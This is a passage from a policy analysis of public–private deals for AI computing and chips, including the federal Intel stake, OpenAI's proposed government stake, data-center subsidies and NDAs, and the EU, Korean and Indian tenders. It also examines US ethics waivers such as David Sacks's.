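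NNSA's process for selecting Amentum appears reasonable from public information. Any interested company could read the request and respond by the same deadline. The developer has to finance everything and restore the land afterward, according to NNSA's synopsis of the request. But the announcement of Amentum's selection omits the rent, the length of the lease, the number of rival proposals and the name of the AI company that would use the computers.

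Amentum doesn't have a lease yet, so NNSA may publish more later. During the lease negotiations, the public could lose much of what it gained from the competition, because Amentum no longer has to outbid anyone and NNSA would be embarrassed to walk away after announcing a winner. Keeping the second-best proposal open until the lease is final would help. A bond or a guarantee from Amentum itself would also help, because a bankrupt project company could do little to keep its promise to restore the site.

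These competitions didn't cover Portsmouth, the 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, because it isn't one of the four sites. More public land may become available for data centers. The order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to identify contaminated sites that data centers could reuse, and the Defense Department to look for suitable land on its bases.

### The Three Mile Island loan

Federal lending has so far gone more to electricity than to data centers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years to match the electricity its data centers use.

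Microsoft's contract makes this loan fairly safe, and certainly safer than one to a young company whose main assets are chips. But Constellation could probably have borrowed the money privately for the same reason. In that case, the public mainly contributed a lower interest rate, and much of the benefit may go to Constellation's shareholders.

### How the government got 9.9% of Intel

The government's deal with Intel, which makes chips and doesn't build AI data centers, is the best-documented example of federal shareholding in the industry. In 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to $7.8 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories. The grants were tied to construction milestones, and Intel had received $2.2 billion by mid-2025. Intel was also due to receive about $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the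 military and intelligence agencies.

In August 2025 officials turned the unpaid money into a purchase of stock. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, includes the contract. The government agreed to pay out $8.87 billion, and Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The shares bought with the $5.695 billion of remaining grants work out at $20.74 each. The Secure Enclave shares cost $20.00 each and stay in escrow until Intel receives the money for them. If Intel never receives some of that money, for any reason, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares for free.

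The government paid an average of $20.47 a share for its Intel stock, which Intel (2025) described as a discount to the market price. It also received five-year warrants to buy roughly another 5% of the company at $20 a share. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling its factories, since a sale would let the government buy cheap stock at the other shareholders' expense.

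The shares give the government very little formal power. It has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against everyone else's, except for votes that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell the shares for the first year. After that it can sell them only through offerings to many investors, which makes it difficult to pass them quietly to a favored buyer.

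In the deal, the government released Intel from its obligations under the main grant agreement as far as the law allows. The law professor James Fallows Tierney points out in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that the deal also removed clawback and profit-sharing terms from the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. Before the deal, if Intel had abandoned a subsidized factory, officials could have stopped paying and tried to recover money. Now they mostly have to rely on the government's Intel stock, which would probably lose value if Intel abandoned a factory.

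The way the deal came about has also caused trouble. On August 7, 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately because of alleged conflicts of interest. Republican Senator Tom Cotton had just questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Tan told Intel's employees that he had always met high legal and ethical standards. He met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the White House on August 11, and Intel's board approved the deal on August 22.

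In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner (2026) alleges that the board gave in to "extortionary threats" and received nothing that the government didn't already owe Intel. As evidence that Intel got nothing, he quotes a post in which Trump wrote "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". He also accuses the directors of serving their own interests, since the voting agreement makes it harder for other shareholders to replace them. He wants the court to cancel the shares.

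The defendants reject these claims. Lutnick argues that federal law authorized the arrangement and that it is important for the defense industry (Rami and Griffin, 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*). He has asked the court to dismiss the case, as have Tan and other directors. The Commerce Department moved the suit from Delaware state court to federal court in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*). The case was still open in late August.

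The CHIPS Act may not let the Commerce Department take shares in companies. The Act provides for grants and loan guarantees and doesn't expressly mention federal shareholding. According to Tierney, the department argues that its discretion over grants includes the power to demand stock as a condition. When Congress was writing the Act, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required equity stakes, but Congress didn't adopt it. That is some evidence against the department, though Congress may have declined to require stakes without meaning to forbid them. Intel warned investors that the government or a court could later find its deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". A ruling against the department would also threaten its later CHIPS Act stakes, including those in IBM and GlobalFoundries.

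Paisner's suit is a useful check on the government's legal authority but a poor way to protect taxpayers, because Intel's shareholders would have had no reason to sue if officials had overpaid. He complains that the public paid too little. If he is right that the government paid only money it already owed, taxpayers got 9.9% of Intel for free.

The government's stake in Intel has gained value so far. Intel's shares rose by more than 300% in the year after the first reports of the talks, despite a 37% drop from their peak in June 2026. Part of the rise comes from huge demand for AI chips, and the government won't realize the gain until it sells. Still, the original grants would have given the public no shares.

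### Other federal stakes, and whether they are a good idea

The federal government had made 31 equity deals by August 2026, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes them. The deals cover steel, minerals, chips, nuclear power, rocket motors and quantum computing. In the Financial Times' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former Pentagon official writes that Congress has clearly authorized only a few agencies to buy shares, such as the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. The Commerce, Energy and Defense departments have mostly stretched laws about grants and supply chains.

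The deals also vary in what else the company gets. The agreement for 10% of Trilogy Metals, a Canadian exploration company, included approval of a road in Alaska that the company needs to reach its mining claims. This combination is especially worrying because officials should decide road permits on their merits, and a company that needs one is in a weak position to refuse a request for shares.

The best argument for federal stakes is that markets have left some dangerous gaps. The US was once the leading producer of rare-earth magnets but now depends on China for them. The former Pentagon official calls the current deals messy and possibly illegal, but thinks shareholding could help fix such gaps if Congress set clear rules. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* adds that American firms compete with foreign ones that have heavy state support, and that a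 federal stake can reassure private investors. Unlike grants, shares also give the public part of the profit when it takes a risk on a company.

This case is reasonably good for a mine or a chip factory that private investors have avoided. It is much weaker for the leading AI developers and cloud companies, which have raised enormous sums without help.

In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, Cato's Scott Lincicome (2026) argues that government stakes in companies make political connections more valuable than good products. Investors chase companies the government might invest in next, while rivals without a stake look riskier and have to pay more for capital. He calculates that Intel would be worth $268 billion less if its shares had kept pace with the chip industry. He admits that some of the difference must reflect Intel's own turnaround, so the figure is best read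 as an upper limit on how much government backing added to Intel's value.

Some of Lincicome's examples are more convincing than others. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions, and it used that veto to stop the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. This is direct evidence that government ownership can change a business decision. Lincicome also cites the defense company L3Harris, which won two very large missile contracts three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor unit. But the Pentagon may have invested because it badly needed rocket motors, in which case it would have bought them anyway. He also raises officials' personal ties to some of the companies, which the officials' financial disclosures can help to check.

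Tierney objects that the government took on Intel's risks without getting any control. He thinks public money should buy real influence over the company. His proposals and Lincicome's would lead to nearly opposite contracts, since Lincicome fears the board seats Tierney proposes.

Both may put too much weight on formal control. CSIS is somewhat reassured that the government has no seat on Intel's board. However, Trump put Tan's job in doubt with a single post when the government owned no Intel shares. A voting agreement can't do much about that kind of pressure. Rules requiring officials to publish their contacts with a company and to sell the government's shares by a fixed date would probably do more. A defense bill pending in August 2026 would have explicitly let the Pentagon take stakes, subject to some limits.

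### Payments for chip export licenses

The government has arranged to receive a share of Nvidia's revenue without owning any of the company. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD, the two main American designers of AI chips, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. American Companies' *OpenAI offers US government $42 billion equity stake* also mentions this deal. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, with 25% going to the government. On $10 billion of sales, the government would receive $1.5 billion at the first rate and $2.5 billion at the second.

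The argument for this arrangement is that if a sale is safe, the public may as well share in the profit. But export controls exist because some sales are not safe, and the government now collects more money when officials approve more sales. Its legality is also doubtful, since the law bars fees for export license applications and the Constitution bars taxes on exports.

Outsiders can check less about these payments than about the Intel deal, because Intel had to file its contract with securities regulators, while license applications are confidential. A tax that Congress set in advance for every seller would raise similar money without the government negotiating privately with each company.

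### OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Under the proposal, the other leading American AI developers would also contribute 5%. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

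According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, talks on the plan had gone on for more than a year but remained "conceptual", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly negotiated directly with Trump and Lutnick. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join. OpenAI declined to comment to the *Financial Times*.

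Congress would probably first have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest and spend the proceeds, as American Action Forum's *AI* explains. These choices matter more than the size of the government's stake. Holding nonvoting shares in a fund that sells them on a schedule would be very different from letting a cabinet secretary vote the shares.

Altman makes the usual case for public ownership, that citizens should share in AI's gains, but 5% of OpenAI is worth only about $125 per American. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would receive roughly $6. The payments would become meaningful only if many companies joined and their value rose several times over. A rival bill from Sanders would take 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies and give the government seats on their boards. His office estimates that the shares could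 fund a $1,000 yearly dividend for everyone.

Some investors doubt OpenAI's motives. One who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer more of a "political move", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The timing looks awkward because the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, and was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

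A gift to the treasury isn't corruption if no official gains personally from it, and Altman may well believe in the plan, since he had promoted public wealth funds before. But a company that gives a government $42.6 billion while waiting for its permission could reasonably hope for something in return. The shares would also give officials a financial reason to help the company grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes, and this could affect how they regulate it.

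American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also objects that a government that owned part of every leading AI developer would have less reason to care whether they competed, because it would earn money whichever one won. US antitrust law restricts people from sitting on the boards of two rival companies for much the same reason.

A tax on AI profits would avoid most of these problems. The public would get part of the gains, and no official would have to negotiate with a company or decide when to sell its stock. But fast-growing companies can go for years without taxable profits while their share prices rise sharply. That seems to be the best reason to prefer shares, and it supports holding them through a passive fund as much as it supports being an active shareholder.

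### Local tax relief

States and towns can give up large sums for a single data center. Good Jobs First, which campaigns for more accountability in business subsidies, calculated in 2016 that eleven large data center deals had cost an average of about $1.95 million per job. Newer sites could cost more. A 6% sales tax exemption could cost $1.8 billion for a one-gigawatt site. If the site brought 250 permanent jobs, the ratio OpenAI predicts at Portsmouth, that would be $7.2 million per job.

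Cost per job can understate a data center's benefits, because one with few workers can still pay a lot of property tax. A deal's value also depends on whether the company would have come anyway. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have happened there without it. If that is right, the exemption worked for Virginia but not necessarily for the country, since many of those data centers would presumably have gone to another state. States could save money by agreeing not to compete in this way, but each would have a reason to break the agreement.

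### Nondisclosure agreements

Developers now routinely ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Lee Hedgepeth's *An Alabama mayor signed an NDA with a data center developer*. These agreements can keep residents from learning about a deal and objecting to it. Hedgepeth used a public records request to obtain one from Columbiana, a town of about 4,500 people.

Columbiana's mayor at the time, David Mitchell, signed the nondisclosure agreement without consulting the city council or the public. It required him to keep secret, for the "sole and exclusive benefit" of the developer, DigiPowerX, any information the company considered confidential, in any form. The agreement is undated. Mitchell did not respond to Hedgepeth's request for comment.

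Mitchell lost reelection by a wide margin in August 2025, but his administration had already approved the expansion. His successor, Lisa Davis, told a town meeting that the city could not stop it. DigiPowerX plans to put 17 modular buildings less than 2,000 feet from a middle school, using 22 megawatts at first and perhaps 70 later. Its representative would not name the customer. Davis won one concession, a closed-loop cooling system, after her administration made clear that the city couldn't supply industrial amounts of water. An earlier public discussion might have produced more concessions.

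Hedgepeth's account does not show that Mitchell took money or had a private interest in the project. The agreement still removed a safeguard, because the council and the voters are the main check on a mayor who negotiates badly or dishonestly. In nearby Bessemer, the mayor, the city attorney and at least one economic development officer signed agreements about a 4.5-million-square-foot data center. The city has refused to release the agreements.

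Companies have legitimate secrets. Landowners will raise the price if they learn that a rich technology company needs their fields, and a rival could use a leaked design. A fair confidentiality agreement could cover land purchases and technical details for a few months and expire before the council votes. There is no good reason for it to cover the company's name, the tax relief, or the power and water the site will use. The Columbiana agreement was about as broad as such an agreement can be, because it let the developer decide what was confidential.

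### Proposals for clawbacks

AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes much stricter terms. The institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the AI industry, would prefer to end federal subsidies for data centers. If they continue, it wants every form of federal help to include an automatic clawback in proportion to how far the company falls short of its promise. For example, a company that received $50 million for promising 100 jobs but created only 60 would repay $20 million.

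Officials would check the jobs against the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance instead of taking the company's word. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because the records already exist and an automatic rule leaves less room for an official friendly to the company to excuse a failure.

Clawbacks for data centers have two practical problems. Companies promise so few permanent jobs that they can often keep the promise while the public still gets a bad deal, so a good clawback should also cover investment, power costs and completion dates. The company that signs may also be a special purpose vehicle with no money left to repay the subsidy. AI Now's proposal would address much of this second problem by requiring projects to disclose their ultimate owners and applying subsidy limits and enforcement to the parent company.

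The rest of the package is harder to defend as a safeguard against corruption. AI Now proposes capping executive pay at $5 million and barring federally supported data centers from using gas or nuclear power, which would rule out the plan for Savannah River. It would also bar companies that receive federal support from taking state or local tax breaks, which has the clear benefit of preventing one project from collecting subsidies at every level of government.

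### How the deals compare

| Deal | Competition | What is public | Exit terms | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River lease (in negotiation) | Open request for proposals | The winner and the project's size, but no rent or tenant | The developer must decommission the project and restore the land | Safety, security and permit reviews before building |
| Three Mile Island loan | No contest between borrowers | The borrower and the amount | The borrower repays over time | Federal rules on estimating loan losses |
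| Intel stake | None | The full contract | The government may sell after a year but doesn't have to | A shareholder lawsuit, after the deal |
| Chip license payments | None | The rates that officials announced, but not the license files | No known end date | Very few |
| OpenAI stake (proposal) | None, since OpenAI made the offer | Press reports | Undecided | Probably a vote in Congress |
| Columbiana data center | None known | The secrecy agreement, after a records request | No known clawback | An election, after the approval |

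Of these deals, Savannah River is the best on competition, and Intel's is the best on disclosure, mainly because Intel is publicly traded. OpenAI was still private when it made its offer, although it was preparing to go public.

A more general weakness is that the checks come late. Paisner sued more than six months after Intel's board approved the deal, and Columbiana's voters replaced their mayor when it was too late to stop the project. NNSA took almost ten months to go from its request to Amentum's selection, so publishing the proposed rent and guarantees for 30 days of review before it signs the lease would hardly slow the project.

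## How programs in Europe and Asia choose private partners

The European Union, South Korea and India published rules for supporting AI computing and then invited companies to compete. The United Kingdom did this for sites but not for its agreements with AI companies. Published rules make favoritism harder, though they don't guarantee that anyone will bid.

### The EU's seven gigafactories

The EU plans up to seven large AI data centers, which it calls "gigafactories", at a total cost of about €30 billion. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which the EU and participating countries set up to fund supercomputers, is running the competition. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. The sites are modest by American standards. At their minimum full size, all seven together would need 930 megawatts, less than Colossus 2 has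 by itself.

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first, in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, if the EU budgets it | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's money, which would bring the public total to about €10 billion. Private investors would supply the other €20 billion. But only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, as Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) and Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) point out. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which politicians are still negotiating.

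The EU money buys computing time. A private consortium pays to build and run each site. The public buyers pay in installments over five years, starting only when the site works and has passed a technical audit. If the consortium goes bankrupt halfway through construction, taxpayers should lose very little. They could still pay for computing time that researchers and public agencies don't need.

The EU also can't pay more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. If a site cost €5 billion and all of it went to equipment, the EU could pay at most €850 million. The cap keeps most of the risk with private investors, but the maximum EU payment rises with the price of the hardware. A consortium that includes its own chip supplier could therefore gain from overpriced chips, although the fixed limits in the table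 and the scoring of bids on price make this harder.

### Who chooses the winners

Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), EuroHPC JU's Governing Board selects the consortia with help from independent experts and a financial institution that checks each business plan. The criteria include technical quality, financial viability and the effect on Europe's AI industry. The tender is an open procedure under the EU's general financial rules, so any eligible company can bid.

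An earlier FAQ from EuroHPC JU says that member states "will not have any role in the evaluation and selection process" and shouldn't discuss future bids with particular consortia. But national governments have seats on the Governing Board, so their influence over selection depends a lot on whether the board follows the experts' ranking.

Governments are kept at a distance partly for legal reasons. EU law generally bans member states from giving companies aid that distorts competition, unless the European Commission approves it. The ban applies only to aid attributable to a national government. EuroHPC JU reasons that the gigafactory money isn't attributable to one, because no government can steer it toward a favorite. The FAQ warns governments against limiting their money to projects entirely within one country, since that would give them some control over who wins. If governments pay more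 than the EU does for a site to get extra computing time, state aid rules apply to the excess.

Spain will test this separation because its government would be both a buyer and part of a seller. Spain is one of the 18 countries that Agence Europe lists as signatories of the joint purchasing agreement. Its government also belongs to the consortium behind the Spanish bid, along with the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The rules allow public bodies to join consortia, and Spanish officials may well keep the two roles apart, but rival bidders have no easy way to check. It would help if Spain's representative publicly recused themselves from the award decision.

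Another weak point is the expansion phase, which accounts for 80% of the planned EU money. EuroHPC JU would give that money to the winners of the first phase without a new competition, much as a successful prototype can lead to a larger contract under the US "other transaction" rules. To limit renegotiation, the tender caps the price per unit of computing performance at the original bid. This is useful, but computing usually gets cheaper, so a flat price could look expensive by 2030.

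The regulation gives the public some control after the award. Each site must send the Governing Board a yearly audit report and data on how the EU's computing time was used. A public body made up of the Commission and the paying countries must approve any change of ultimate control or major financial restructuring. If a technology supplier belongs to the consortium, the contract must include "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards", which the regulation doesn't define. A consortium without a supplier must choose one by fair and open criteria.

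Bidders also have to declare money from foreign governments, including any contributions of €4 million or more per country over the last three years. This could reveal a bidder that can offer a low price only because another state is subsidizing it.

### Sovereignty terms and moving deadlines

The EU wants these sites to reduce its dependence on American technology. European owners must control the company that leads each consortium, and the site's core data must stay in the EU. But EuroHPC JU opened the tender to companies from all OECD countries and some others, because what it needs "might not be fully available in the EU market". Major customers, such as the big American cloud companies, can also run their part of a site exempt from some of the sovereignty terms, though the site must still screen their users.

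Open Future, a think tank, objects that the customers most able to make a gigafactory profitable are the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which a large non-European cloud provider holds a dominant position. Its members might gain from such a rule, but the concern is reasonable, because a site that sells most of its capacity to Microsoft, for example, would be European mainly in a legal sense.

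EuroHPC JU has not awarded any contracts yet. In October 2026 it postponed the deadline for bids from November 12 to December 3, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no offers had arrived. The lack of offers is weak evidence that companies aren't interested, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

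On November 5, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) to February 4, 2027, so that national governments could finish their budgets. El Derecho, citing unnamed sources, reports that the deadline for large sites has since been extended to December 30. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027.

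In 2025 the EU received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, but these were non-binding and aren't a good guide to how many bids will arrive. To bid, a consortium must line up billions of euros while most of the public money is still uncertain.

### The UK's growth zones and memoranda

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where data centers get faster planning decisions and help connecting to the grid. It later promised some zones cheaper electricity. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, and by early 2026 ministers had added zones in north-east England, Wales and Scotland.

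Places competed for zone status, and the government published criteria such as access to at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030. But many sites already have a landowner or developer, so choosing the site can amount to choosing the company. Culham is different because a public body, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, owns the land and can look for a developer separately. The large investment and job figures in the government's announcements are forecasts by the program and its partners, not results.

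The UK government did not hold a competition for its memoranda of understanding with AI companies. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July 2025, and published both. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible investment in data centers, the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither memorandum is legally binding or obliges the government to buy anything, and the companies can withdraw too.

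The memoranda don't involve any purchase, so signing them without competition is defensible. The risk is that officials who have spent a year exploring one company's products will later tailor a tender to those products. Publishing the memoranda reveals little about whether this happens. Publishing records of the meetings that followed and giving rivals the same early access would be better protection.

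### South Korea's failed tenders

South Korea planned a National AI Computing Center worth up to 2.5 trillion won, or around $1.8 billion. A new company with public and private shareholders would own it, and state-backed banks would offer loans. The science ministry's first tender closed in May 2025 without a bid. A second tender on the same main terms closed in June, also without a bid.

Korean companies and press reports blamed terms that gave the government control while leaving businesses with much of the risk. The public side would hold 51% of the shares, so the private partners could put up almost half of the capital and still lose every important vote. The government could also require them to buy its shares, so they might need a large sum just when the project was doing badly. The center also had to use a rising share of Korean-made AI chips, whether or not customers wanted them.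 The ministry changed all three terms before it reopened the competition in September.

| Term | First two rounds | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholding | 51% | Less than 30% |
| Duty to buy out the government's shares | Yes | No |
| Korean-made AI chips | 50% by 2030 | No fixed share |
| Bids | None | One |

The only bid came from a consortium led by Samsung SDS, an IT services company, that also included Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT. They are among South Korea's largest technology companies, and several might have led rival bids if the contest had been more competitive. The ministry got a credible builder but had no competing bid to compare with the consortium's price.

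The ministry made the changes together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The buyout duty looks like the worst of the old terms. It offered the public some financial protection, but the partners might have been unable or unwilling to pay if the company was failing, when the public would have needed the money most.

The ministry relaxed its terms in a sound way, by publishing the new terms and letting every company compete on them. If it had offered the same concessions privately to Samsung, other companies could fairly have complained that they would have bid on those terms too.

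### India's price-matching system

India's government invited companies to rent out AI chips at set prices, so it did not have to find one partner for one huge site. The invitation was part of the IndiaAI Mission, a program of about $1.25 billion that the cabinet approved in 2024. The government subsidizes up to 40% of the rental cost for approved users, such as start-ups and researchers.

Companies must meet technical requirements before quoting a price for each type of chip. The lowest quote sets the price, and other qualified companies can join the program if they match it. For example, if three companies quote 100, 130 and 160 rupees an hour for the same chip, the second and third can join only if they charge 100 rupees.

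This leaves officials little room to favor a supplier, because anyone can compare the prices. It also gives the government other suppliers if one fails. But a company that expects to be able to match the winning offer has less reason to bid low, and a very low price may attract suppliers that later cut corners or deliver late.

In January 2025 the government announced ten suppliers offering 18,693 chips, and later rounds brought the total to more than 34,000 by May. Yotta alone accounted for almost half of the chips in the first round, so the market was concentrated despite the number of suppliers. These totals are government figures for what companies offered, and may differ from the number of chips users can rent.

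Officials have more discretion over who gets the subsidized computing. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam, out of 67 proposals, to build an Indian language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Choosing an AI developer requires much more judgment than comparing hourly prices, so India probably needs published scores and conflict-of-interest checks most at this stage.

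### Strict terms and the number of bidders

South Korea offers the clearest evidence that strict public terms can drive bidders away. The evidence from elsewhere is much weaker. India had more suppliers, but it asked less of them, since a company could join with chips in an ordinary data center and didn't have to finance a new campus. The EU's results aren't available yet, and its delay for medium sites was caused by national budgets, not strict terms.

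Some terms also burden bidders more than others. A public majority stake or a forced buyout can change whether an investment makes sense. Disclosing owners, publishing the contract and accepting an audit cost very little compared with a multibillion-euro project, and the public may be better off without a company that refuses to bid because of these requirements. When a tender fails, governments should therefore give up some control before they give up transparency, as South Korea did.

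Splitting up the work could attract more bidders than weakening the terms. A government that mainly needs computing time can buy it from several suppliers, as India does, and replace one that performs badly. This works less well for training the largest models, which usually takes a great many chips in one place. The EU wants to train such models, so it may have to accept only a few bidders for each large site. In that case, independent cost estimates would have to provide some of the check on prices that competition normally provides.

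## What financial disclosures and ethics waivers show

An open competition protects the public less if the officials who set the policy or pick the winner own part of the industry. US disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent this, but they have large gaps, and most of the best-known recent disputes over AI policy involve those gaps.

### The criminal conflict-of-interest law

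The main statute, section 208 of the federal criminal code, applies to almost everyone who works in the executive branch. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* makes it a crime for officials to participate personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that they know affects their own financial interests. Those include the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, and any organization where the official is a director or employee or is negotiating for a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the violation was willful.

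Two conditions narrow the law. The decision must involve a "particular matter", meaning one that concerns specific people or companies, or a clearly defined group such as chipmakers. It must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's interests, as the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) explains. An official who helps decide the fictional company Northlight's lease breaks the law if they own shares in Northlight, but probably doesn't if they own shares only in a software company that may someday rent Northlight's computers.

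An official with a conflict of interest can recuse (stay out of the decision), sell the asset, or get an ethics waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the interest. Full-time officials who sell can usually postpone the tax on their gains, but special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days in a year and may keep outside work, can't. The person who appointed the official can grant a waiver after finding that the interest is small enough to be unlikely to affect the official's work. Federal rules also exempt some small holdings automatically, such as $15,000 or less of publicly traded stock in the companies involved.

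Recusal works well for an official with one conflicting investment. An AI adviser who owns AI companies, however, would have almost nothing left to do after recusing from AI decisions, so the temptation to use a waiver instead is greatest for officials with the largest conflicts.

Prosecutions under this law are rare. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal cases, had counted only two for fiscal year 2026. That could mean most officials obey the law, or that prosecutors find it hard to prove what an official knew. Separate ethics rules require officials to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, but breaking those rules isn't a crime.

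Section 208 doesn't apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or judges. The usual argument for exempting the president is that nobody else can do the job, so a president who had to recuse from trade policy because of a family business would leave a constitutional duty undone. The Justice Department made this argument in 1974, and Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989. The argument is a good reason not to require recusal, but a weaker one for letting presidents keep assets that create conflicts, since they could sell them before taking office. Presidents still have to disclose their finances, and the bribery law covers them.

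### What disclosure forms reveal and hide

Senior officials list their assets, income, debts and outside positions on a public form every year, and must report most stock trades within 45 days. They report values in ranges instead of exact amounts. The lowest range is $1,001 to $15,000, and the higher ones include $1–5 million and $5–25 million. An official who reports ten stakes at $1–5 million each could therefore hold anywhere from $10 million to $50 million in total.

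The forms can be very detailed in other ways. On an earlier form, Burgum, now the Interior secretary, traced a real estate fund through several companies to a single building in Fargo, North Dakota. But filers don't have to explain what a private company does or who its customers are, and many part-time officials file confidential forms that the public never sees.

Obtaining the public forms also takes work. Anyone can request a staff member's form through the White House's *Public Disclosures* page, but only by naming the person. Reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, spent a year collecting more than 3,500 records for over 1,600 Trump appointees. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Trump Team Financials*, many agencies answered slowly or not at all.

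### David Sacks's two waivers

David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He was an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The White House granted him two ethics waivers that March, one for crypto and one for AI, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that the White House didn't post the AI waiver online until June. In May, before that waiver was public, Sacks helped negotiate a very large sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates.

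The crypto waiver covers matters "of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That means rules for the whole industry rather than decisions about one company. Sacks and Craft had already sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. He kept some hard-to-sell stakes in private companies. The largest were BitGo, at about 2.5% of his total assets, and Lightning Labs, at about 1.1%, Fortune (2025) reported. The White House reasoned that such stakes, at less than 3.8% of his investments, were too small to affect his work.

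This share-of-assets test is lenient toward the very rich. The waiver didn't give the total value of Sacks's assets, but *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington* (Shontell, 2025) cites an estimate of $2 billion for his net worth. If his investments were worth that much, 3.8% would be $76 million, compared with $19,000 for an official with $500,000 of savings. In *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025), Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specializes in government ethics, criticized the use of percentages.

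Judging a financial interest by its share of an official's assets has some logic, because a billionaire has less reason than most people to bend a policy for $19,000. But $76 million could tempt almost anyone. The federal rules on waivers, *5 C.F.R. Part 2640*, also let agencies consider the dollar value of the interest and the importance of the official's role. Publishing the dollar value would let outsiders judge whether the White House had weighed these factors sensibly.

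General rules can also be worth a lot of money to investors. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price. BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers, advertised its service as a good fit for the new law, then filed to go public two months after the law passed. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Jessica Hoffman, Sacks's spokeswoman, told The New York Times that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be true, but an investor can profit from a law that helps the whole industry. Craft exited BitGo in 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks.

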